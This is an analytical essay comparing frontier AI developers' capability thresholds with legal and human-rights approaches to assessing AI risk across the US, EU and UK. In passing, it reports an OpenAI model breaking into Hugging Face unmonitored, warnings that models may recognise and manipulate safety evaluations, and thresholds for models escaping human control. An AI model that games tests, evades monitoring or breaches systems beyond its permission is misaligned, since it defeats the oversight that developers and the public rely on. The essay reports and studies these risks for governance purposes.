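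Finally, the developer ties safeguards to the result. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic commits to filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the weights. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Anthropic sometimes strengthens safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as when it released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards although it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

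Anthropic also releases its most capable model as Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations the company has vetted. Setting the safeguards at the right level is difficult. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests. The filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Some legitimate scientists therefore lose access, and the developer has to decide how much of this loss to accept.

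Reaching a threshold can also stop work on a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to hold back work on it until the safeguards are ready.

### How the three frameworks differ

The table below compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but still applied the existing thresholds to a new model the following month.

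| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that resist human control |
| Severe harm | Threats to human existence, or the destabilisation of global systems; no figure | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm "at severe scale"; no figure |
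| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold since April 2025 | A threshold of its own |

Companies that commit to thresholds don't all agree on which dangers need one. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it tests its models for that ability and filters dangerous requests. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and cyber was the first domain in which one of its models reached the Critical level.

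The companies also disagree on how bad a harm must be to meet their thresholds. OpenAI gives figures, so an outsider can work out that an accident killing 200 people would fall below its threshold. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. This gives Anthropic more room for judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to show that it has misapplied its own standard.

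Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with risks other companies already create. None of the three companies gives a formal vote to the people who would be harmed.

### How OpenAI selects risks, and why it dropped persuasion

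OpenAI set out how it chooses its domains in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can track the ability closely.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale shown in the table.
- **Net new.** People could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
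- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

The last criterion overlaps with remediability in the UN Guiding Principles. Under those principles, a single characteristic is enough to make a harm severe, but a risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to get a threshold. Many scams would fail the "net new" test because scams are an old problem. A slow loss of jobs is not instantaneous, and a government could respond to it over time. Sexual images of one child, however grave, fall far short of the required scale.

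This selectiveness makes sense for a framework that can hold back a release. If every serious harm had a threshold, a developer would either stop releasing models or stop treating the thresholds as real limits. But the measurability criterion means a danger can drop off the list simply because nobody has devised a good test for it. OpenAI partly deals with this through a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet tie to safeguards in the same way.

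Persuasion was on OpenAI's main list until 2025, when the company decided that it did not fit its criteria. Under the earlier framework, a model would have reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI planned to rely on monitoring after release and on its terms of service, which would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying.

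In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. His objection has some force, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would be dangerous whatever the company's terms of service. But ordinary political disinformation does its damage gradually and existed long before AI, and terms of service may be a reasonable way to deal with it.

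Google DeepMind made the opposite decision later in 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic tests for a similar capability but has no threshold for it. It found that a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, though slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

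OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its published commitments. In May 2026, it issued a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so the new document covers manipulation as well as loss of control, neither of which is among the three domains in the older framework.

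### The definitions in Californian and New York law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

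When New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the act's definition required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments adopted California's definition, including the figure of 50 people and the condition of a single incident. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027.

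Both laws set thresholds far below OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law but not under OpenAI's framework. However, the requirement of a single incident narrows the legal definition. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after conversations with the same chatbot, the law would not add the deaths together, and none of the three routes would clearly apply anyway. The definition gives many separate harms less weight than one disaster, without any argument for doing so.

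The Carnegie report describes the approach behind SB 53 as "trust but verify". The state lets companies decide how to manage risk, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Illinois and New York have since adopted a similar framework.

### How companies applied their thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's cyber threshold had the most visible effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, and would pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules.

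By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks. It introduced monitoring that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing this requires at roughly 20%. OpenAI took these expensive measures before anyone outside the company had used the model.

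OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

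OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the first warning. Supporters could say the threshold worked as intended, because the safeguards were in place before the public got a useful model. Critics could say that the framework's highest danger level had delayed the product by less than a month. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but with so short a delay, much depends on safeguards that the company designed and judged itself.

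Anthropic's most important decision concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under its policy, the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also reached if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Because improvements multiply, if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement rather than an 18-fold one.

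This threshold has been hard to apply. In February, when an earlier version was in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. After examining unpublished data, the independent evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not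 crossed the threshold by then.

On 10 November Anthropic stated, in an amendment to the documents for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a system card for Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered a single model rather than the direction of the company's research.

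Using forecasts makes the threshold more protective, because benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant past acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts METR had seen.

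Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy commits it to logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats, doing ambitious security research, testing its models systematically for harmful tendencies, and publishing risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Who holds companies to their thresholds

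Critics object that a limit means little if the company that sets it can also move it. The history of Anthropic's policy supports this objection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

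Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay highly capable models in two main situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk but its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July, only months before declaring that it had met the threshold.

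OpenAI has also loosened its promises. It once ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but since 2025, Fortune reported, it has been willing to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

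Anthropic defends its change as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The company gave up a firm promise because of a problem it expected, and any competitor could use the same reasoning.

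A better reply is that revision is sometimes an improvement and that outsiders can now see it happen. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes. Its July revision clarified that the automated research threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. This arguably made the threshold harder to reach, yet the company declared it met four months later. METR publicly disagreed with the company after seeing private data. SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a framework, justify any material change within 30 days, and follow what they have published or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can still weaken its framework first, and a promise that Anthropic makes only in its voluntary policy may fall outside the law. The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that thresholds will reliably halt a dangerous model,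 but it is weaker against the more modest idea that they force a company to add safeguards and explain itself at a point it named in advance.

### Dangers that nobody is testing for

A developer can also fail to foresee a danger and so have no threshold or test for it. Anthropic gave this as one reason for abandoning fixed tests in 2024, saying they "may miss emerging risks". Even a known danger can surprise a developer that underestimates its model. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the company was not monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

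The tests may become less informative. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test could pass and still be dangerous in use. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

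Companies have responded by relying less on a fixed list of tests. Anthropic now asks for an argument that the risk is low, supported by evidence about a model's tendencies and safeguards as well as its abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the safety cases that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations, though it accepts that AI is harder to analyse so rigorously.

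The threshold for automated research also covers some dangers that nobody has identified. Anthropic reasons that if AI greatly accelerates its own development, all the listed threats and others could appear very quickly, so the acceleration is itself a warning. This helps with unknown dangers that come from greater ability, but not with harms that depend on how people use fairly ordinary abilities. For example, a model can keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night without any rare skill, and a developer that tests only for dangerous expertise would have no reason to look at those conversations.

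## The case for assessing rights risks where a model is used

The company that runs the chatbot app is better placed to notice such conversations. It may know that the user is fifteen, it can see how late and how often the user chats, and it chose to market the app as a companion. Supporters of assessment at the point of use think most human rights risks are like this, because whether an output harms someone's rights depends on who uses it, on whom, and under what law. A deployer usually knows all this, while a model's developer often knows very little of it, so the deployer should assess the risk.

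Suppose a model can guess people's religion from their social media posts. A researcher might use it, with the posters' consent, to study online abuse of religious minorities without harming anyone. A police force that used it on people at a demonstration would probably violate their privacy. In a country that punishes people for leaving a religion, the same guess could lead to someone's imprisonment. The output is the same in each case, so a single score for its gravity would average over very different situations. For the same reason, BSR could infer the scope of generative AI's harms from the number of users, but found their gravity and remediability much harder to estimate.

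Much existing law also applies at the point of use. An employer that unlawfully discriminates against women in hiring is liable whether it relied on a model, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager. The people affected know whom to complain to, and a regulator that already understands hiring or lending can judge the complaint.

### Why a developer cannot remove every risk from the model

BSR concludes that comprehensive mitigation in the foundation model "may not be possible or appropriate". It may not be possible because safeguards against particular harms are hard to design before the model's uses are known. This is even harder for open models, which anyone can download, because their developers are less able to find out how the models are used.

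General restrictions on a model may not be appropriate because a safeguard that suits one product can spoil another. Most companies want a model that refuses to write racist abuse, but a team building a filter for such abuse may need examples to test it on. If a developer adds many general restrictions, the model gets worse at legitimate tasks. Anthropic had this problem with its biology filters for Fable 5, even though they covered a fairly narrow danger. A far wider range of material might violate somebody's privacy or dignity.

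BSR thinks deployers are better placed to identify the risks of their own use and the problems that appear once people start using a product. But it does not conclude that developers can leave the work to their customers. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, one company may have to update the app's filters, another may have to train the model further, and a third may have to clean the data.

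### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that companies build with those models. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate others.

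The definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

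The definition therefore covers fundamental rights, but it also requires that a risk be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot that discriminates against millions of people affects their rights, but the discrimination may not meet that condition, since much weaker models discriminate too.

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part.

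### What the third draft made optional

The third draft, in March 2025, divided systemic risks into two lists. Developers had to assess the four risks on the first list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The second list was optional. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), it covered risks to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as major accidents, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. An earlier draft had called the second list "additional" and put discrimination on the compulsory list.

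Developers still had to consider the optional risks that were reasonably foreseeable, but the draft instructed them to select a risk for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define levels of risk, including one it would not accept. External assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified. A developer that left out discrimination would therefore not have promised to withhold the model at any level of discrimination, and its assessors would have no duty to ask why discrimination was left out.

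In the preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), reproduced by Digital Watch, the drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. This is close to the general case for assessing risks where a model is used, since most of those laws regulate what a company does with data or a product. The drafters also said that the absence of a specific measure did not release developers from their duties.

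### The replies to the drafters

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed both the drafters' reading of the Act and their confidence in other laws. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that, under the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. If hundreds of products use the same model, an ordinary flaw can do very widespread damage. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues agree that mass adoption alone can create a systemic risk, and report that the Act's lead negotiators made the same point in a public letter to the Commission. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer, so this is good evidence of what some legislators intended. But the Act's definition of systemic risk still includes the word "specific", regardless of a model's reach.

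CDT also argues that some rights risks meet the narrower test. It cites research on prejudice against African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also become more prejudiced against it. This finding undermines the assumption that discrimination will disappear as models improve. It is weaker evidence that discrimination is specific to the most advanced models, because a risk can increase with capability and still exist in much less capable models.

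The argument about other laws is stronger. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and a product may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories even if it runs on a model with systemic risk. If the product is high-risk, its maker must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. CDT argues that a flaw in the underlying model can fall outside this duty, because redesigning the product will probably not change the model. The duty to check data for bias applies to the model's developer only if that company is also the provider of the high-risk system.

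The other three laws also leave gaps. Data protection law matters to developers, but it may not cover every model. European data protection authorities decided in 2024 that whether a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, must be assessed case by case. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a developer that runs neither has no such duty. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

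Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add a practical reason for involving developers. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset for training AI, because the dataset was open. Most training datasets are closed, so the developer is often the only company that can search them and remove such material. A deployer cannot inspect the data and can only block some of the resulting images.

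The two replies are less independent than they look, since Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office. Their article attributes the change to pressure from corporate interests, but its direct evidence is thin, consisting of a remark at a closed workshop about reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The other laws have gaps whatever the motive for the change, and the drafters could rely on those laws to protect fundamental rights only if the laws covered them.

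### What the final Code requires

The final version, published in July 2025, dropped the optional list. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, instead requires developers to use two methods to identify systemic risks.

| | The four specified risks | Other possible systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
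| What a developer must do first | Treat all four as systemic risks and assess them | List the risks that could be systemic, then decide which of them are |
| How it decides whether the risk is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | The same tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |

For the second column, the developer must draw on examples that include privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Every developer that signs this chapter of the Code must therefore consider fundamental rights, but it must fully assess a particular rights risk only if it decides that the risk is systemic. It then has to write scenarios for the risk, test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

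The final Code also kept the condition about capabilities, as an "essential" characteristic of systemic risk, while a model's reach and the difficulty of reversing a harm are only "contributing" ones. A developer about to release a model that can edit photographs, for example, has to put sexual deepfakes on its initial list. But people already make them with older models that anyone can download, so the developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it. Another developer could keep similar risks on its list because the Code lists discriminatory bias and abilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights as possible sources of systemic risk. Under the Code, developers are to resolve doubts in good faith, with regard to the probability and severity of harm.

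The experts who led the drafting of this chapter prefer the narrow reading. In a statement published with the final text, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and worried that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. Their concern is reasonable for a regime meant for exceptional dangers, but the narrow reading leaves most rights risks to whatever other laws require.

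### Article 27 and the postponed duties

One of those requirements is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, which makes some deployers assess rights risks at the point of use. As adopted in 2024, the article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, education, public benefits and policing.

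Before first using such a system, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. It must also identify the people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, and explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It reports the results to a national regulator. This process resembles the assessment in the UN Guiding Principles, and a model's developer could not complete most of it before release.

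Article 27 does not cover most private companies. It would apply to the employers in BSR's example of a biased CV-screening chatbot because they were public bodies, but a supermarket chain that rejected the same women with the same tool would not have to carry out the assessment.

Even the deployers it covers now have more time. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Those for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which had been due to start in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

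The postponement weakens the drafters' reason for leaving fundamental rights to other laws, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about who can best assess these risks. They counted on the Act's chapters on AI systems, and part of that protection will be missing until December 2027. Until then, a bank can introduce a new system for scoring borrowers without an Article 27 assessment, and the developer of the underlying model can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. Data protection and ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply to the bank. The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026, so EU law now deals directly with one of the harms on the old optional list.

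### What deployers cannot see

Deployers may also be unable to assess and address rights risks well. Many are small organisations without staff who can examine a model, and BSR warns that those closest to a model's use may lack the resources and skills to deal with its risks. A clinic might buy an app that the vendor built on another company's model. The clinic may notice that the app gives worse answers to patients who write in Turkish, but it cannot retrain the model and may have no contact with the model's developer.

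The law also does not guarantee that information will reach the clinic. CDT complained that the third draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their data but not to share this with the companies building on their models. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that a developer could withhold information about any optional risk it had not selected. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) had already argued that regulators should require critical information to flow along the supply chain. Without that information, a deployer asked to assess a system has to guess at part of it.

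A flaw in one model also appears in many products, and each deployer may see too few cases to detect it. Suppose a model recommends 30% of men for interview and 27% of equally qualified women. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex a year would expect 30 men and 27 women on its list, a gap that chance could easily produce. The employer would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 1,000 employers of this size used the model, about 3,000 women a year would lose interviews, and few employers would have reason to suspect it.

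The model's developer could generate thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and run the comparison before release. An employer with the right skills could do this too, but it makes little sense for 1,000 employers to repeat the same test, and they could not correct the model afterwards. Because retraining is expensive, BSR wants developers to press their data suppliers to find such problems early.

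This argument works best for flaws that carry over with the model from one product to another, such as bias, leaks of training data and poor performance in some languages. It works less well for the police force that uses a model to guess protesters' religion, because the model may be performing as intended and the harm comes from the force's decision to use it.

### The United Kingdom as a test case

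The United Kingdom already leaves most of this responsibility to deployers. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness praised the country for separating rules for models from rules for uses. After an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the arrangement does not protect people well enough.

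Part of the problem arises at the design stage, because the relevant laws apply mainly once somebody deploys a system, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory power. Computer Weekly reported similar evidence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, that they can neither approve nor refuse a new AI product in advance.

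The cause of a harm is often hard to trace after deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI systems are opaque and that people are often unaware that AI has affected them. Someone who loses a benefit payment may first have to discover that software was involved, then work out whether the mistake came from the training data, the model, the app built on it or the settings that officials chose. A human who approves the decision may not help much, and the committee does not accept the mere presence of such a person as meaningful oversight.

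Victims may then struggle to get a remedy from the model's developer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, issued a statement on how existing English law applies to AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's conclusion that developers of foundation models are, in most circumstances, unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, contracts will remain the main way of allocating AI risk between companies in a supply chain. A person who loses a benefit has no part in negotiating those contracts. A large developer can usually negotiate better terms than a small deployer, which supports the committee's complaint that developers pass on liability.

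The committee therefore wants an AI Bill that requires due diligence from everyone who designs, develops or deploys high-risk systems, with duties that depend on each company's role and how serious the risk is. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee would also prohibit very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies.

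The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified some of the same gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models.

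The British experience is good evidence against leaving everything to deployers under the present law, but weaker evidence against the principle of assessing risks where a model is used, because British law on the use of AI is also patchy. Britain has not yet tried requiring deployers to carry out thorough assessments and publish them, and making them liable for their mistakes.

### Who should assess what

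The UN Guiding Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it, which offers a way to divide the work of assessing risks. Deployers will often cause the harm, since they make the final decision about a loan or a job. They should therefore assess what they control: whom the system affects, how much staff rely on it, and whether people can challenge the result. The supermarket chain should do this even though Article 27 doesn't require it to.

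A model's developer is more likely to contribute. It should look for the flaws that many products would inherit and for misuse it can reasonably foresee. In the recruitment example, it would test whether the model treats men's and women's names differently, try to correct any bias, and give the results to the companies that build on the model. The maker of the screening tool would test again, because its own instructions to the model could bring the bias back. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also counts companies that train an existing model further ("fine-tuners") as separate actors. A fine-tuner should check what its training has changed.

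When a developer is only linked to a harm, as when a police force misuses an otherwise sound model, the developer can use its leverage by enforcing its terms of use or ending the contract. It has much less leverage over someone who has downloaded an open model, which is a reason to examine foreseeable misuse more closely before releasing one.

These categories are easier to apply after a harm than before it. A developer cannot know in advance whether it will contribute to a harm or only be linked to it, and its position can change. If 50 employers report that the model rates women lower and the developer does nothing, it can no longer claim the bias was unforeseeable. But BSR warns that such reports may not reach the developer when a deployer has little contact with the companies further up the chain.

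## The case for one assessment that covers both

A developer that divided the work with its deployers in this way might still keep two lists of risks. Its human rights staff would rank harms such as biased hiring and sexual deepfakes, while its safety staff tested whether the model could help with biological weapons under a separate policy. Supporters of a single assessment see no good reason for the split. A catastrophe would harm people who have rights, so a method for ranking harms to rights should be able to include it.

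### How a catastrophe fits into a salience ranking

An engineered epidemic would kill some people and damage the health of many others. Because someone would have released the disease on purpose, it would also be an attack on their security. Life, health and security of person are all recognised human rights. Under the UN definition of severity, the epidemic is as severe as any harm can be, because it is fatal, it could reach millions of people, and the deaths would be irreversible. It therefore belongs at the top of the ranking despite its low likelihood.

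On this view, a capability threshold is a tool for managing one entry on the list, much as an inspection of the fire doors is a tool for managing one risk in a clothing factory. Other entries need other tools. An invented developer's list might include these four:

| Risk | Rights most at stake | Tools the developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon | Life, health, security of person | Capability threshold, filters, protection against theft of the weights |
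| Users make sexual images of real people | Privacy, rights of the child | Searches of the training data, blocks on outputs, a complaints process |
| The model rates women's CVs lower than men's | Non-discrimination, work | Paired tests before release, warnings to deployers |
| Violent material traumatises data labellers | Health, decent working conditions | Counselling, limits on exposure, better pay |

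One practical advantage of a single list is that it sets no minimum number of deaths. An AI-assisted attack that killed 40 people could fall short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but it would still rank near the top of a single list. So would a series of suicides after conversations with the same chatbot.

The developer would also have to ask who would suffer most in a catastrophe. An epidemic is likely to kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and a cyberattack on a power grid is worse for someone on a home ventilator than for a healthy neighbour. A capability test does not address this question, although the answer could affect which safeguards the developer builds and whom it warns.

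Safeguards against catastrophe can themselves harm rights, which is the strongest practical reason for a joint assessment. A filter that looks for weapons research has to scan users' conversations, which affects their privacy. If it also blocks legitimate virology research, patients may wait longer for treatments. If separate teams assess safety and human rights, one might record only the danger that the filter reduces and the other only the intrusion. A joint assessment would show both to the same people, who could then look for a narrower filter.

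### What human rights law says about foreseeable threats to life

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, gives this view legal support. It explains what the right to life requires of states. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights. It is separate from the Human Rights Council, whose members are governments.

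The committee calls life the supreme right, because people cannot enjoy any other right without it. States must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including those from private persons and companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies, so it cannot wait for the first deaths before it acts. The duty requires reasonable measures, but not ones that would place a disproportionate burden on the state.

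Two further passages are relevant to frontier AI. The first requires a state to regulate companies based in its territory if their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. This matters because a few countries host nearly all frontier developers, while an epidemic could spread anywhere. The second concerns weapons of mass destruction, which the committee describes as destroying human life "on a catastrophic scale". States must take all necessary measures to stop these weapons from spreading, including to non-state groups. Developers' biological and chemical thresholds address the same danger, so treating it as a human rights issue is consistent with existing law.

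The comment is weaker support for what a company should do, because it addresses states. A company's responsibility comes from the UN Guiding Principles, which include the right to life but leave the company to assess its own risks. The committee also discussed autonomous weapons but not general-purpose models.

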